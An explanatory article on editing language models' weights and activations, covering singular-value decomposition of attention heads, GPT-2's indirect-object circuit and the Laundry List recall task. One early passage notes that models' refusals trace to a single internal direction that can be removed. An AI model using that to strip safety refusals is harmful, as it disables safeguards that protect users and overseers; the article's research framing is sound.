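# Editing a language model's weights and internal representations to improve its performance, and the risks of doing so

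## What can be edited inside a language model, and how a gain is measured

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the stored numbers set by training. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 873 million of them. Editing a model means directly changing numbers inside it after training. An activation intervention changes the vectors the model computes during a run and leaves the weights as they were. A weight edit changes the stored weights, so it acts on every later input.

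Researchers have used such edits to correct facts and to test explanations of how models work, and some have tried to make a model better at a task. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) set a few internal signals in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and raised its accuracy at naming the missing item of a three-item list from 64% to 86%. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had improved itself by editing its own weights.

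Editing matters for AI safety because it could help people control models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that people keep discovering what a large model can do, including harmful behaviour, years after its training. They proposed reverse-engineering as a more systematic response. The usual remedy for bad behaviour is more training, which changes many weights at once and leaves no readable account of the change. An edit that did only what its author intended would let people correct a model without retraining it, read the correction, and undo it if it went wrong. Fan and colleagues compare this to reverting a commit, a recorded change to a program's source code.

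A higher score on one test does not meet that condition, since the same edit may have changed other behaviours that nobody measured. Precise edits also work equally well for harmful purposes. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced models' refusals of harmful requests to a single internal direction, and anyone who can find that direction can remove it.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. A good next word for the prompt "She put the keys in the drawer. Later she opened the" is "drawer", and the model has to produce it at the final token, "the".

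The model starts by looking up a vector for that token, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. This vector is the beginning of the token's residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result back. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

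Each layer has two parts. One consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a score for its own position and every earlier position j, turns the scores into positive shares A(i, j) that sum to one, and adds up what it copies from each position in those proportions:

```
score(i, j)  =  x_iᵀ · QK · x_j
output(i)    =  sum over j of  A(i, j) · OV · x_j
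```

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, and QK and OV are two products of the head's weights. QK determines how much attention the head gives each position, and OV determines what it writes to the residual stream. In the example, a head with a suitable QK matrix gives "drawer" a large share of its attention at the final "the". If its OV matrix is also suitable, it then writes a vector there that makes "drawer" more likely as the next word. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can change one head without altering the outputs of the others in that layer, although later layers will receive a different sum. A label such as "8.10" means layer 8, head 10.

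An attention head works with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has (64 versus 768 in GPT-2 small). Heads can therefore use separate subspaces, which are small sets of directions within the stream, such as a line or a plane, without interfering with each other. When one head writes to a low-dimensional subspace and a later head reads from it, the subspace acts as a communication channel between them.

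The layer's other part is the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one or more matrices, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) builds on research that treats MLPs as editable memories made of keys and values. In this view, a pattern in the input activates a unit, which then adds its stored vector to the MLP's output. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

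### Splitting a matrix into components

The OV matrix of a single GPT-2 small head has 768 rows and 768 columns, almost 590,000 entries. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix W into simpler pieces:

```
W  =  s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ  +  s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ  +  ...
```

Each v is an input direction and each u an output direction, all of length one. W maps each v to the corresponding u multiplied by the singular value s. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The outer product uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v.

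A matrix with two rows, (3, 0) and (4, 5), is small enough to do by hand. It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and the input (1, −1) into (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. The inputs are at right angles and so are the outputs, because 3×3 − 9×1 = 0. These pairs, shortened to length one, are therefore the singular directions: s₁ = 6.71 goes with v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and u₁ = (0.32, 0.95), and s₂ = 2.24 goes with v₂ = (0.71, −0.71) and u₂ = (0.95, −0.32). Multiplied out, the decomposition reads:

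```
[3  0]     [1.5  1.5]     [ 1.5  -1.5]
[4  5]  =  [4.5  4.5]  +  [-0.5   0.5]
```

The piece with the 4.5s turns every input into a multiple of (1, 3). For example, it sends (1, 0) to (1.5, 4.5) and (1, −1) to zero. Because its outputs all lie on one line, this matrix has rank one. In general, the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values.

A head's OV matrix has rank 64, because the head compresses 768 numbers into 64 before expanding them again. The matrix therefore splits into 64 rank-one components. Merullo and colleagues number them from zero, in order of size, and write "8.10.1" for component 1 of head 8.10. Their code multiplies from the other side, so in their paper the output line follows v instead of u. This decomposition is useful because each component can write along only one line, so a researcher can move its output along that line and observe the effect.

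### The basic operations

Two of the operations are activation interventions. A researcher can discard what a head computed for the current text and put a chosen vector in its place:

```
head output  →  c·u
```

With u taken from one of the head's components, the number c sets how far along the line the output lies. Merullo and colleagues used this to control a signal while bypassing the head's attention altogether. A gentler operation adds a vector to the residual stream and keeps everything that was there:

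```
x  →  x + c·d
```

Researchers often compute the direction d by averaging the model's activations over prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes this common method, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) also builds d as a difference of means.

The weight edits have formulas of their own:

```
zero one singular value        W  →  W − s_k·u_k v_kᵀ
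add a rank-one term            W  →  W + p qᵀ
weaken writing along u         W  →  W − a·u uᵀW
```

Zeroing a singular value deletes one component and keeps the rest. A model stores a head's O and V matrices separately, so Merullo and colleagues split the edited product between them by giving each matrix the square root of the remaining singular values.

A rank-one edit changes the output for an input x from Wx to Wx + p·(qᵀx), so it adds the vector p in proportion to how much of x lies along q. An input at right angles to q gives the same output as before. Rank-one edits are therefore useful for changing one response while keeping the others, provided that the other inputs are at right angles to q.

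The last formula, for a direction u of length one, multiplies whatever W writes along u by 1 − a and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. If u = (1, 0) and W is the small matrix from before, whose top row is (3, 0), then a = 0.05 turns that row into (2.85, 0), and a = 1 turns it into (0, 0). With a = 6 the row becomes (−15, 0), which is five times as strong as the original and has the opposite sign. Published edits span this range. The 27-billion-weight model of Fan and colleagues used 0.05 in one edit of itself, while Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had used 6 when it repaired a small model that looped. The word "removal", often used for this formula, is accurate only when a = 1.

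### When an intervention and a weight edit have the same effect

Suppose the small matrix is the output matrix of an MLP, and the first number of its input is always 2 while the second, t, varies with the text. Adding (0.5, 0) to the matrix's first column shifts every output by 2 × (0.5, 0) = (1, 0), which is equivalent to adding the fixed vector (1, 0) to the residual stream. Adding (0.5, 0) to the second column shifts the output by (0.5t, 0), which is zero when t is 0 and (2, 0) when t is 4. No fixed vector can reproduce this shift, but an intervention that recomputes its addition at every token can. For example, the edit W − a·uuᵀW is exactly equivalent to subtracting, at each token, a times the output's component along u.

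Syed found the constant case in a real model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model has no bias terms, the fixed vectors that many networks add after a matrix multiplication, but some of its internal channels hold almost the same value whatever the text. If channel c has mean value μ_c and an edit changes its column by Δ_c, the edit adds roughly the vector b = Σ μ_c·Δ_c at every position. To test this, Syed replaced a trained edit of four such columns, spread over the first three layers, with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. On 96 mathematics problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the weight edit and 11.5% with neither. The match was imperfect, since the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edit.

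The effect of an intervention also depends on where it acts. A layer's MLP returns x + W·F(x), where x is the input, passed through unchanged, and F(x) is the features that the MLP computes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that editing W leaves the x term alone, whereas rescaling the layer's total output changes both terms. For example, if W is 1 and F(x) equals x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, the inputs 1 and −1 give 2 and −1. Doubling W changes these outputs to 3 and −1, while multiplying the total output by 1.5 changes them to 3 and −1.5. A researcher who tested only positive inputs therefore couldn't tell the two changes apart.

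Editing weights and editing activations are more alike when the changes are very small. Adila and colleagues show that a small change to an MLP's input has the same form, to first order, as a small change to the weights that multiply it. Only a change to the MLP's output matrix has no such counterpart. Large changes still differ, and training both kinds of edit together, with a constraint that kept them in separate directions, beat training either kind alone by up to 3.8%.

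An intervention needs extra code every time the model runs, and that code can use different settings for different prompts. A weight edit is saved in the model's file, so everyone who uses the file gets the same setting.

### Editing from a mechanism and ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the examples, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every trainable weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which doesn't require knowing what any weight does. LoRA, a very common variant that needs less memory and compute, restricts the change to low-rank matrices, but gradient descent still sets their values.

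An edit can also start from a discovered mechanism. A researcher first works out that a certain head carries a certain signal, then writes the change that this account calls for. This makes the edit a test of the account, because a wrong account should mispredict which outputs change. Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee a useful edit, however. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* cites a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues that a unit's interpretability is only a weak guide to how well it steers the model. The distinction between edits based on a mechanism and edits found by training is not always clear. In Syed's experiment, gradient descent chose the columns, and the explanation in terms of constant channels came afterwards.

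### Questions to ask about a reported gain

If an edit depends on the right answer, a user who doesn't already have that answer can't obtain the gain. In the list task, for example, Merullo and colleagues set the internal signal according to the position of the correct item. The resulting rise from 64% to 86% is still good evidence that this signal governs recall.

A gain also needs to be measured on held-out problems, which played no part in designing or choosing the edit. When someone tries many edits and keeps the best, its score will be partly luck. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, allowed GPT-6 Astra up to 50 runs of a smaller model to search for each edit. On the nine-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B, its best candidate scored 29.69 percentage points above the original on the mathematics problems used in the search, but 0.35 points below it on the held-out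 set. The unedited model already solved 97.70% of the held-out problems, so there was little room for improvement, and Astra ultimately kept the original weights.

Sampling also adds randomness, because a model that draws its words at random gives different answers on different runs. Fan and colleagues reduce this noise with a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds and are compared on each problem. Suppose an edit raises a model's score from 50 to 57 correct answers out of 100 by fixing 12 wrong answers and breaking 5 right ones. The standard error of the difference is 4.1 points with pairing, compared with 7.0 if each model answered a separate set of 100 problems. Even with pairing, a 7-point gain could be due to chance, so any percentage should be reported with the number of problems.

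Researchers also tested whether edits for mathematics affected other abilities. Hu and colleagues found that a small model edited for mathematics improved by 20.10 points on scientific problems but did not improve on scientific programming. Syed found that a model's score on a programming test fell from 34.1% to 29.3% after a mathematics edit, but the test had only 164 problems, so the drop could be due to chance. Neither result proves harm, and tests can only reveal side effects on the abilities they cover.

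A gain can also be compared with the gain from a random edit of equal size. Syed trained 1,398 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which solved 15.4% of the test problems before editing. Training raised this to 42.9% when the weights were chosen by the size of their gradient, but only to 16.3% when they were chosen at random, so at that size most of the gain depended on which weights were trained. With 139,750 weights, random choice reached 43.4%, close to the 45.5% reached by choosing on gradient size. A good result from an edit of that size is therefore weak evidence that the edit was made in the right place. Larger edits don't always gain more, either. In three searches by Hu and colleagues, changing 1,023 values gained 29.45 points, while changing 1,037,572 gained 5.00.

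The last comparison is with ordinary training. Syed ran it because earlier reports of edits by GPT-6 Astra left it out. A LoRA that changed 409 million weights scored 41.0%, no better than training only 1,398 weights. The small training runs took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor.

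## The signal GPT-2 uses to avoid repeating a name

The text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such texts, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

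They also worked out which attention heads produce this result. Merullo and colleagues knew from this work which heads affect which, so they could check whether a new method would find the same connections in the weights alone.

### The circuit behind the task

A circuit is the set of heads and connections that carries out a task. Wang and colleagues looked for this one using path patching. They ran GPT-2 on a prompt, but replaced the signal from one head to another part of the model with the signal it sends when the prompt contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrank, the connection mattered. They measured this preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. On average, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the repeated one.

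Working backwards from the output, they found a chain of attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. At the last token, "to", the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 put about half of their attention on the second "John" and pass the signal on. The mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, also at the last token, copy whichever name they attend to, and the inhibition heads' signal steers them away from "John".

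The whole circuit has 26 heads, including some backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Testing an edit by removing a component can therefore show a small effect even if the model normally relies on that component. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the logit difference, but it is an incomplete explanation, since a deliberate search for weak spots found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

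An inhibition head could steer the mover heads away from "John" by passing on the name itself or by passing on its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserted them into runs on the original ones. Swapping "John" and "Mary" in the first clause changes where the repeated name stands but not which name it is. With outputs from swapped prompts, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With outputs from prompts that had the same word order but different names, it fell only to 2.45. A simple formula approximated all six combinations that they tried:

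```
logit difference  ≈  2.31·P + 0.99·T
```

P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted. T is 1 when the signal carries the repeated name, 0 when it carries an unrelated name and −1 when it carries the other name in the prompt. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. Lengthening the start of the text made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the signal encodes a relative position. Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the signal contains.

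### Finding a connection in the weights

All of these findings came from running the model. Merullo and colleagues wanted to read the connections from the stored weights, and began with a measure that Elhage and colleagues had introduced, the composition score:

```
CS(W₁, W₂)  =  ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)
```

The earlier head writes with the matrix W₁, the later head reads with the matrix W₂, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The formula follows the convention of multiplying vectors from the left, so W₁ acts first. For the link from an inhibition head to mover head 9.9, W₁ is the inhibition head's OV matrix and W₂ is the mover head's QK matrix, because the signal changes where the mover head attends. For the link from a duplicate-token head to an inhibition head, W₂ is the inhibition head's OV matrix, because the signal is part of what that head copies.

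The score is easiest to understand when both matrices have rank one. The earlier head then writes along one line, the later head reads along another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 if the lines coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case nothing the earlier head writes reaches the later one.

The score was too noisy to use on whole matrices. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than an inhibition head paired with a random head. A real connection can get lost when the components of a head are averaged together. A single component's score depends only on its output direction, because its singular value cancels out of the fraction. The square of the whole head's score is the average of its 64 squared component scores, weighted by the squares of the singular values. Suppose all 64 components are equally strong, but the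 one carrying the signal scores 0.20 and the other 63 score 0.04. The whole head then scores 0.047, compared with 0.040 if every component scored 0.04, and ordinary variation between heads can easily hide a difference that small.

Merullo and colleagues therefore computed the score one component at a time. Component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average for head 8.6 when paired with mover head 9.9, and each of the other inhibition heads also had a dominant component. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far higher with the inhibition heads than its others did. When the researchers ran the model on random tokens with some repeats inserted, these two components separated the repeated tokens from the rest quite well.

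*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) offers a reason why the singular directions of a QK matrix, which are defined by linear algebra alone, would match signals that the model uses. A head should give a high score to the pairs of vectors it should connect and a low score to all others. If the vectors on each side are perpendicular to one another, the head separates the pairs best when its singular vectors line up with them. But a head with 64 components can't give more than 64 features their own perpendicular directions, so the match need not hold for every signal.

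The method failed on one of the three kinds of link between heads that Merullo and colleagues tested. An induction head continues patterns, so after "A B A" it attends to "B". It finds "B" with the help of an earlier head that marks each token with the token before it, in this case marking "B" as "preceded by A". In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 writes these marks and head 5.5 uses them, but no component of 4.11 stood out when the researchers scored it against 5.5, so the lack of a high score does not show that two heads are unconnected. This may be because the mark has to identify any of thousands of tokens, which takes many directions, whereas a signal for whether a token is repeated needs only one.

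A high composition score can also mislead. Of all the components in earlier layers, 8.3.0 had the highest score with mover head 9.9, yet deleting it barely affected how 9.9 chose between the two names. Head 8.3 seems to do a different job. In a test with 84 pairs of verbs and nouns, it gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the verb, such as "book" after "reading", and about 5% to one that did not. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it directs 9.9 towards relevant words. But adding a multiple of 8.3.0's output to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to those words only from 9% to 12% on average, and the results varied across examples. Researchers can therefore use the composition score to choose candidates, but they still need to test each one by experiment.

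### Deleting one component

Merullo and colleagues tested the components of the inhibition heads by deleting them one by one and measuring an inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. If head 9.9 gives 0.75 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.05 to the first "John", the score is 0.70, about the unedited model's average. The score is 0 if both get equal attention and −1 if all the attention goes to the first "John".

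Each edit set one singular value of an inhibition head's OV matrix to zero, such as the one for component 8.6.2, and rebuilt the head's weights from the other 63 components. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score on the indirect object prompts by 7–14%, which would take a score of 0.70 to between 0.65 and 0.60. The exception was head 7.3, where an edit had little effect on its own. These drops are modest, but each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact.

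In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues kept one component in each inhibition head and deleted the other 63. When they kept the components with the highest composition scores, the inhibition score was about 0.3, so four components out of 256 retained close to half of the original effect. When they kept each head's largest component instead, the score was only 0.04. For this task, a component's composition score was a much better guide to its importance than its size.

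These edits made GPT-2 worse at avoiding the repeated name, which the researchers intended because they were testing an explanation. The edits did not depend on the right answer, since the researchers used the same changed weights for every prompt. However, the inhibition score measures attention, not how often the edited model would name the wrong person.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the approach to every head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They gave each component a number between 0 and 1 that scaled its contribution, and trained these numbers to reproduce the original model's predictions with as few components as possible. They replaced whatever this scaling removed with activations from a slightly altered prompt, so that later layers still received normal-looking input. With about 9% of the components left, the model was 70% accurate on their version of the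 indirect object task, compared with 79% for the full model.

They also found that one head can have several functions. In mover head 9.6, one component separates names from action words such as "went" and "gave", another responds strongly to people's names, and the largest responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text. Removing the whole head would disrupt all of these functions, so editing a single component is more likely to leave other behaviour unchanged.

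### Choosing a name by moving along a line

Deleting a component can show that it matters but not what it represents. To find that out, the researchers looked at where a component's output lies on its line. In ordinary runs, an inhibition component's output fell on one side of zero when the name to avoid came first and on the other side when it came second. Merullo and colleagues then set the position on the line themselves. They used 200 prompts, 100 with the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to") and 100 with it second ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"). In each run they discarded the output of head 8.10 and replaced it with c times the output direction of component 8.10.1. Their results for different values of c were as follows:

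| Change to c | "John and Mary ... John" | "Mary and John ... John" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less attention to John; inhibition score rises | Less attention to Mary; inhibition score falls |
| Higher | Less attention to Mary; inhibition score falls | Less attention to John; inhibition score rises |

The signal on this line must be about position. Lowering c makes the mover head avoid the first of the two names, and raising c makes it avoid the second. (Which direction counts as "lower" is arbitrary, because reversing both of a component's singular vectors gives the same component.) If the line encoded a particular name, the same vector could not have worked on prompts with different names. The vector also came from the stored weights and replaced everything head 8.10 had read from the prompt, so it contained no information about John or Mary. If the line encoded "avoid the repeated name",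 each change to c would have moved the inhibition score in the same direction for both word orders.

The signal arrives at the last token, so changing c can shift the mover head's attention from one name to the other only if the tokens for the two names differ in a way that depends on their order. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model represents the names as something like a numbered list, and that the inhibition signal points to an entry in it.

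Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same way did not switch the mover head between names, and neither did scaling 8.3.0. This suggests that inserting an arbitrary large vector is not enough to produce the effect. However, other researchers have questioned whether interventions on a subspace reveal the mechanism a model normally uses.

Merullo and colleagues could also change which name the mover head avoided by intervening one step earlier, just before the inhibition heads. They added a vector built from 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the names, which added or removed the "duplicate" signal without changing the prompt.

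The intervention on 8.10.1 is of limited use for improving the model because whoever sets c has to know which name is right. It also could add almost nothing on this task, which GPT-2 already does correctly 99.3% of the time. On ordinary web text, however, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested the same signal on longer lists, where GPT-2 often fails.

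### Adding a component during training

Merullo and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Pythia-160m, another small model. Its developers published 144 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals during training. Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, which affects mover head 9.5 mainly through a single component, 6.6.2. As in GPT-2, the component's output is positive or negative depending on which name the model should avoid.

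The checkpoints made a different kind of weight edit possible. Merullo and colleagues took the 6.6.2 matrix from the fully trained model and added it to the same head in earlier checkpoints:

```
OV(earlier 6.6)  →  OV(earlier 6.6) + component 6.6.2 of the final model
```

Adding the component strengthened inhibition in the earlier checkpoints, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. Unlike the intervention on 8.10.1 in GPT-2, this edit did not require knowing the right answer, because the added component computes its output from the prompt. The same edit can therefore push the mover head away from the first name in one text and the second name in another.

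Adding one rank-one matrix did improve the earlier checkpoints, but the matrix came from a model that had already learned the skill. Further training would have produced the same improvement, and this method cannot provide an ability that no trained model has. The component still worked among weights that differed from the final model's. Because it changed the mover head's attention, the earlier checkpoints must already have been able to produce a suitable input for it and use its output.

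### Rotary embeddings and larger models

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on existing knowledge of GPT-2 small, one of the most thoroughly studied language models. They also could not compute every composition score for models with rotary position embeddings. These models encode position by rotating the vectors that a head compares, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them:

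```
score(i, j)  =  x_iᵀ · W_Q · R(i − j) · W_Kᵀ · x_j
```

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and R is the rotation. Because R changes with the distance, there is no single QK matrix to split into components. Links that run only through OV matrices do not have this problem.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by applying the rotation to the token vectors before the comparison, instead of leaving it in the middle of the formula. They prove that, under mild conditions, one QK matrix per head then gives the correct scores. This let them search for channels in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma-2 2B, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small.

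Their method explains each case of a head attending from one token to another. They split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier parts of the model, then split each output along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. They rank these pieces by how much they contribute to the attention and remove them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Most signals lay along a single singular direction, consistent with the one-dimensional channels of Merullo and colleagues. Removing these signals often had a measurable effect on the indirect object task but changed the residual stream very little.

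The circuits for the indirect object task had an average of 87 parts in Gemma and 85 in GPT-2, but Gemma's signals were harder to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts in which it was strongest, then had a model judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The three models differ in more than size, and a language model's judgment is weak evidence about any single signal. Still, the results suggest that finding a narrow channel in a larger model may be easier than working out what it means, and an edit based on a mechanism requires both.

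In GPT-2, the input to mover head 9.9 depended on which name came first, and the signals for the two word orders pointed in roughly opposite directions. Franco and colleagues see this as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders. When the right name comes second, several heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token, so that 9.9 matches the two. When the right name comes first, the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. One would also expect opposite signals if, as Merullo and colleagues found, the two sides of a single line represent the first and second name positions.

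Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same heads for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but that some of the signals between those heads were specific to one language. An edit to one direction might therefore work in English and fail in Spanish, even though the same head is active in both.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of portable signals in a much larger model, Meta's 80-layer Llama-70B. They gave it a list and a request such as "find the fruit", and saved the query vectors, which determine where a head attends, from a small set of heads in the middle layers. They then inserted these vectors while the model was looking for a vehicle in a different list. In 86% of cases, the model ranked the fruit in the new list above the other items. The heads also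 worked for finding people by profession (84%), but hardly at all for rhyming words (4%).

Like the position signal in GPT-2, the inserted vectors worked on items that had not been in the original prompt. But they represented the meaning of the item to look for and filled the entire query of each selected head, so this experiment does not show that a single direction would have been enough. Inserting the vectors had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model could then mark the matching items as it read them and had less need to search for them at the end.

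## Recalling the missing item from a list: the Laundry List task

In the indirect object task, the model chooses between two names, so a signal that distinguishes only "first" from "second" is enough. Merullo and colleagues built the Laundry List task to test whether the inhibition heads can also single out one item among many, and whether the limits of the heads' signal explain GPT-2's mistakes on longer lists.

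### The task and where GPT-2 fails

A prompt names N objects to buy, then gives the order of buying them and stops just before the last one. With three objects, a prompt of this form might read:

```
Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and a banana.
First, I will buy the banana, then the pencil, and then the
```

The right answer is "cup", the only object that has not yet appeared twice. Merullo and colleagues generated 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20, 4,500 in total. They drew the objects from a set of 22 everyday items, such as "notebook", "leash" and "steak", and varied the opening words of both sentences.

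In the Laundry List task, the shorter list is shuffled and its sentence is worded differently so that GPT-2 cannot solve the task with its induction heads alone. If both lists had the same order, an induction head would only need to find the shorter list's latest object in the full list and copy whatever came after it.

The task engages the inhibition heads. When GPT-2 predicts the last object, these heads attend to all the repeated objects and suppress them. In the example, suppressing "banana" and "pencil" should leave "cup" for the mover head to copy.

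GPT-2 small answers correctly on 64% of the prompts with three objects and about 51% of those with four, where random guessing among the listed objects would give 33% and 25%. Accuracy falls further as the list grows. It also depends heavily on the missing object's position, because the model is strongly biased towards the last item. Reordering the same objects can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The transformer architecture doesn't obviously explain this failure, since an attention head can attend to any earlier token.

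Larger models also become less accurate as lists get longer, but more slowly. Merullo and colleagues tested Pythia models and Meta's OPT models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The largest Pythia, more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small, still did well with around 10 objects. The researchers expect larger models to develop mechanisms with more capacity, but leave open whether scaling can solve the problem and whether those models use a different mechanism altogether.

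### One component reaches only the ends of the list

The researchers first repeated their intervention from the name task, which scales the output of a single inhibition component. With more than two objects, this scaling could not direct the mover head to every item. The head attended mostly to the first or last object, and those in between behaved as if they shared a single point on the line.

The attention formula gives a likely reason. If an intervention writes c·u to the residual stream at the last token, the mover head's score for object j becomes

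```
score(j)  =  b_j + c·k_j          with   k_j = uᵀ · QK · x_j
```

Here b_j is the score without the signal, and k_j measures how well the head's QK matrix matches the direction u with that object's token. Suppose three objects have the same b, and their k values are −1, 0 and 1. Relative to b, their scores are −c, 0 and c. Any positive c favours the last object and any negative c favours the first, so the middle object never wins. If the middle object's b were 0.5 higher than the others', it would win only when c was between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding objects to the list does not change this, because when c is large, whether positive or negative, only the objects with the highest and lowest k can win.

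With more than one dimension, k_j becomes a vector, and a middle object can have its own direction. In a plane, the k vectors of three objects could point to the corners of a triangle. Each object would then win whenever the signal pointed towards its corner, splitting the plane into three wedges.

### Sweeping a three-dimensional space

Merullo and colleagues therefore combined the output directions of three inhibition components, which span a three-dimensional subspace. They set the coefficient on each axis to every multiple of 10 from −100 to 100, which gave 21 values per axis and 9,261 settings in total. At each setting they ran all 250 prompts for a given N and recorded which list position received the most attention on average from mover head 9.9. One sweep took about 2.3 million runs of the model and around 12 hours on a single GPU.

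The paper lists the three components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10. The last is probably a misprint for 8.10.1, the component that switched the mover head between names. As printed, 8.6.10 means component 10 of head 8.6, so two of the three components would come from that head and none from head 8.10. That would be odd, because the paper found a single dominant component in each inhibition head and used head 8.10 for the one-component experiment on lists. Anyone reproducing the sweep from the text would need to try both readings.

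The settings formed an orderly map, with one region that sent the mover head to the first object, another that sent it to the last, and a wedge between them for each additional object. As in the name task, the same setting worked on prompts with different words, so a region must stand for a place in the list, such as "third". As the lists grew, the wedges for the middle objects shrank into a small part of the space. The map for 8 objects already had some irregular patches, and at around 9 or 10 objects these wedges began to break into fragments.

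A simplified picture shows how crowding could cause errors. Suppose the k vectors of N objects have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle. A signal of strength c that points straight at one object gives it a lead of c·(1 − cos(360°/N)) over its nearest neighbour:

| Objects | Width of each wedge | Lead over nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.50c |
| 4 | 90° | 1.00c |
| 8 | 45° | 0.29c |
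| 10 | 36° | 0.19c |
| 20 | 18° | 0.05c |

A head converts scores into shares of attention with an exponential function. With c = 2, the chosen object would get 20 times its neighbour's attention in a list of three, but only 1.8 times in a list of eight. A stronger signal would help only up to a point, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it reaches each head. These figures are only illustrative, since the real subspace has three dimensions and its regions are uneven.

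### The gain in accuracy

For each prompt, Merullo and colleagues set the three components to a point in the region matching the missing object's position, then let the model continue. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. In general, the edited model handled a list about as well as the original handled one half as long, although the improvement was smaller for the longest lists.

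The paper's abstract describes the gain as often "over 20%", which must mean percentage points. The rise from 64% to 86% is 22 points, or about a third of the original score. With 250 prompts, the standard error of that difference is 3.7 points even if the two scores are treated as independent, so chance cannot explain the gain.

However, the model still gave a wrong word on 14% of the prompts with three objects and about 49% of those with eight, even though the setting already contained the position of the right answer. This may be partly because the map shows average attention, so a setting that usually draws the mover head to the third object may send it elsewhere on some prompts. The researchers also chose their regions by looking at head 9.9 alone, although the other mover heads, 9.6 and 10.0, influence the output too.

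### What the intervention had to know

This gain depends on knowing the answer in advance. Someone who knows that the missing object is second in the list can look it up and be right every time, whereas GPT-2 was right 86% of the time with the same information. A short program could compare the two lists and choose the setting automatically, but it could just as easily print the missing word.

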